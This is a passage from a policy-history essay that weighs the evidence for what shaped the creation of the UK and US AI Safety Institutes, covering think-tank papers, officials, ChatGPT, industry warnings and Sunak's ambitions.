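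Nineteen days is a short time for a government to adopt an idea, agree it between departments and publish it in a national security strategy, so officials had probably begun work on the Taskforce before the February report appeared. Even if the report did help create the Taskforce, that unit was for building and using AI. Blair and Hague complained in the report that the state lacked the expertise for democratic oversight of the technology, but they wanted sovereign systems for running public services.

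### The 2021 paper

Whittlestone and Clark published 19 months before the Taskforce was announced, early enough to have influenced it. They also argued for the most important feature of the eventual institute, technical staff inside government who could measure AI for themselves.

The 2021 paper differed from the British institute on access and publication, and someone who followed it closely would have built a public statistics office for AI. The paper ruled out the early access to unreleased models that became central to the institute's work. It also called for public rankings of commercial systems, while the institute at first kept most of its results private.

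Clark did not expect the British institute either. In 2024 he said that if someone had told him two years earlier that a government would create a body to test models before deployment, he would have thought it "highly likely to go extraordinarily wrong", according to Ritchie and colleagues. In September 2022 he had himself asked the US Senate for testing before release, so he may have been exaggerating to flatter the British. Or he may have wanted such testing but doubted that a government could do it well. Either way, his remark is hard to reconcile with a story in which Clark and his co-author drew up a plan in the 2021 paper and saw it through.

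The paper's influence was more likely indirect. Clark's company became one of the testers' main partners, and his 2023 essay, which went much further on access than the 2021 paper, described a team much like the one Hogarth was building. Hogarth could have read the essay, but he had written about the dangers of advanced AI before he took the job, and a researcher-led team was an obvious choice for someone with his views.

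### Why shared phrases prove little

In autumn 2023, Hogarth and then Sunak objected to companies "marking their own homework". Within days of Sunak's speech, James Phillips, a former Downing Street adviser and a lead author of the Sentinel report, used the same phrase in a magazine article about regulating AI (Phillips (2023), in *Mind games*). A reader looking for signs that the Blair Institute influenced the Prime Minister could easily take the shared phrase as one.

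But the phrase is a common British expression for people who judge their own work, and Hogarth had used it seven weeks before Phillips's article. Suppose a speaker on this subject would use it 90% of the time if he had taken his ideas from Phillips, and 80% if he had not. Hearing him use it would then raise a 50% probability that he had done so to only about 53%.

The word "frontier" is somewhat better evidence, because the government first called its unit the Foundation Model Taskforce and put "frontier" into the name in September 2023, after *Frontier AI Regulation* came out in July. Ritchie and colleagues, one of whom was the paper's lead author, say the idea was useful enough to catch on. Between July and September, however, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft founded an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum, so officials could have taken the word from the companies. The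 paper also argued for binding rules on developers, which Britain did not adopt.

### The people who carried ideas into government

Henry de Zoete, who came to Downing Street in 2022 and became the institute's director in 2026, is the best-documented example of someone who brought ideas about AI risk into government. Dunn's *The silent coup* (2026) reports that de Zoete told Simon Case, then head of the civil service, that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand what their models were doing or what risks the models might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. Dunn interviewed dozens of people, most of them anonymously, but Case spoke to him on the record. De Zoete was passing on the companies' own alarm, and nothing in Dunn's account connects it with a think tank's plan.

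TIME's 2024 profile of Matt Clifford credits him with helping to design the Taskforce in the spring of 2023. The UK government's own announcement that April supports this, since it named him to advise ministers on developing the Taskforce until they found a chair. But by then the government had already published the Taskforce's purpose and whom it would report to.

Clifford also knew of the Blair Institute's work. On the day the February report came out, Phillips (2023) promoted it in a Twitter thread, which Clifford recommended as "well worth a read". He may have passed on ideas from the report, but Blair and Hague quoted him in it, so some of those ideas may have come from him.

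Nitarshan Rajkumar made the most direct claim when he left the civil service, writing that he had spent two years "creating the AI Safety Institute", among other things (UKTN, *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service*). Clifford and Hogarth praised his part in it. All three had worked on the project and had reason to think well of it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three outsiders would be.

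Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar joined the technology department in April 2023, after the Taskforce was announced. UKTN reported that he had also advised the department's predecessor, which would mean he was in government before the announcement. Perhaps he began part-time. Either way, he was well placed to influence the turn to safety, but neither account connects him with a particular proposal.

Hogarth, who had signed the open letter calling for a pause in training, brought AI researchers' alarm with him. As chair he could act on it, and the safety brief first appears in full in his September report. Phillips, who had worked in Downing Street from 2020, recalls that his team often spoke to researchers at AI companies and grew worried by what they heard. This shows that concern existed inside government before ChatGPT, but it did not spread far. Dunn reports that Phillips was asked "What's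 AI?" when he warned a group of MPs in 2021 that someone could build political views into AI models.

Phillips also wrote that concern about the speed of progress was behind the decision to establish the Taskforce. That concern fits the Taskforce as it was in October 2023, when he was writing, much better than the Taskforce ministers announced in March, whose stated purpose was national capability. He may have given the later purpose as the original reason, which is easy to do when recalling a decision after its purpose has changed.

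Jess Whittlestone was advising British officials on AI policy in the months before the Bletchley Park summit, according to a 2023 profile in TIME. The magazine did not connect her with the creation of the Taskforce. She wanted the summit to go beyond "pinky promises from companies", but its agreement on testing was voluntary. She also worried that extreme risks were starting to crowd out harms such as inequality and disinformation. If she had controlled the policy, it would probably have been different on both points.

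Several of these people may have influenced the outcome without any one of them deciding it. Dunn describes a "tense" competition for control of AI policy after ChatGPT's release, with at least half a dozen government bodies seeking money, staff and power. Someone who won an argument in one of those bodies could sincerely remember having settled the matter.

### Rival explanations

#### ChatGPT

The government's statements support this explanation. In the March announcement, ministers wrote that ChatGPT and Google's Bard had shown the potential of foundation models, and that they were setting up the Taskforce to keep Britain at the forefront. Michelle Donelan's later comparison with Sputnik also supports it.

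ChatGPT's release explains the timing well, but it doesn't explain as well why Britain chose a testing body, since other governments saw the same product. The European Parliament, for example, responded in June 2023 by adding general-purpose systems to the EU's AI Act.

#### Warnings from scientists and company heads

Dunn reports two early warnings to ministers. Shortly after ChatGPT's release, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, that superintelligence carried huge risks. In early 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI played Sunak a convincing voice deepfake. These meetings may have helped put AI on the agenda, but ministers wrote mainly about opportunity when they announced the Taskforce.

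The public warnings came too late to have created it, since the open letter calling for a pause appeared later in March and the statement on extinction on 30 May. Their timing fits the turn to safety much better. On 12 June Sunak said in a speech quoted by TIME that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers that month as "in a state of panic" after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement. This is stronger evidence of influence than there is for any think-tank paper from the summer of 2023.

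#### The companies' interests

Anthropic asked the US Congress for a voluntary testbed a month before its chief executive promised Sunak access. Voluntary tests suited a company that took safety seriously and hoped to avoid a hastily designed licensing regime. Its proposal was closer to the access promise, in both date and content, than any the British think tanks had published by then.

Company interest does not explain everything that followed. The British asked the companies for their model weights, and the companies refused. The industry was also divided. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, had complained about the attention to safety: "You're putting people off AI".

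#### Sunak's ambitions

Sunak became prime minister weeks before ChatGPT's release. He inherited a stagnant economy and had good connections in Silicon Valley. He was already interested in AI, and Blair and Hague mention a programme to recruit young AI talent that he announced in November 2022. By June 2023 he wanted Britain to be "the geographical home of global AI safety regulation", and he needed something to show the guests at a summit. His ambition is the best explanation for why the work moved so fast and why Britain was first.

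A prime minister's interest was not enough by itself. Boris Johnson warned the United Nations of "pink-eyed terminators" in 2019, but Ritchie and colleagues found that the warning did not immediately lead to any policy. When Sunak was prime minister, millions of people were using an AI product, and company heads were willing to come to Downing Street.

#### The Vaccine Taskforce

The Vaccine Taskforce explains the AI unit's form better than any of the ten proposals, because it more clearly passes the date, match and carrier tests. It existed in 2020, the AI unit copied its structure, and the UK government named it as the model. The Taskforce does not explain why the unit tested AI models, so the warnings and the summit are still needed to explain that.

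These explanations overlap with the proposals. Clark co-wrote the 2021 paper and helped to found one of the companies whose executives briefed both governments, so the executives could have passed on some of the paper's ideas. But Dunn describes a briefing about how little the companies understood their models, and a listener could have taken that as a reason for several policies, including a licence or a pause.

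### The American case

The evidence that the proposals contributed to an institute is stronger for the United States. Before the US institute existed, Clark asked for testing through NIST in his 2022 Senate testimony, and Anthropic did the same in an April 2023 memo that cited the 2021 paper. The memo is a written link between the paper and a request for government testing at NIST, which later housed the institute. Nobody has shown a similar link for Britain.

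The chain of influence stops at Congress, but the Commerce Department created the institute, and neither Clark's testimony nor the memo was addressed to the department. NIST was also an easy choice even without advice, because it already tested some AI systems and could start work without a new law.

Biden's order resembles outside proposals more closely than the institute does, especially in its requirement to report large training runs. GovAI had recommended that requirement, and RAND's critics traced it to RAND. But Biden put the wider Commerce Department in charge of it, rather than the institute, so influence on the order is weak evidence of influence on the institute.

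The main rival explanation for the US institute is Britain's example. TIME wrote in 2024 that the United States, Singapore and Japan had emulated the British body. The US announced its institute a day before Britain confirmed its own, but Britain's Taskforce had already been hiring and planning tests for months. Both bodies were also called the AI Safety Institute, a closer match than anything in the think-tank papers. The shared name suggests that officials in the two governments were talking to each other, though it isn't enough to establish who copied whom.

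Neither the British example nor the Blair Institute's design explains well why the US put its institute in a standards agency. Britain had put its testers close to the Prime Minister. The Blair Institute's staff, in the extract posted as *Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, predicted that the US government "would likely be hesitant" to do public-sector research of this kind, but the Commerce Department announced its institute less than five months later.
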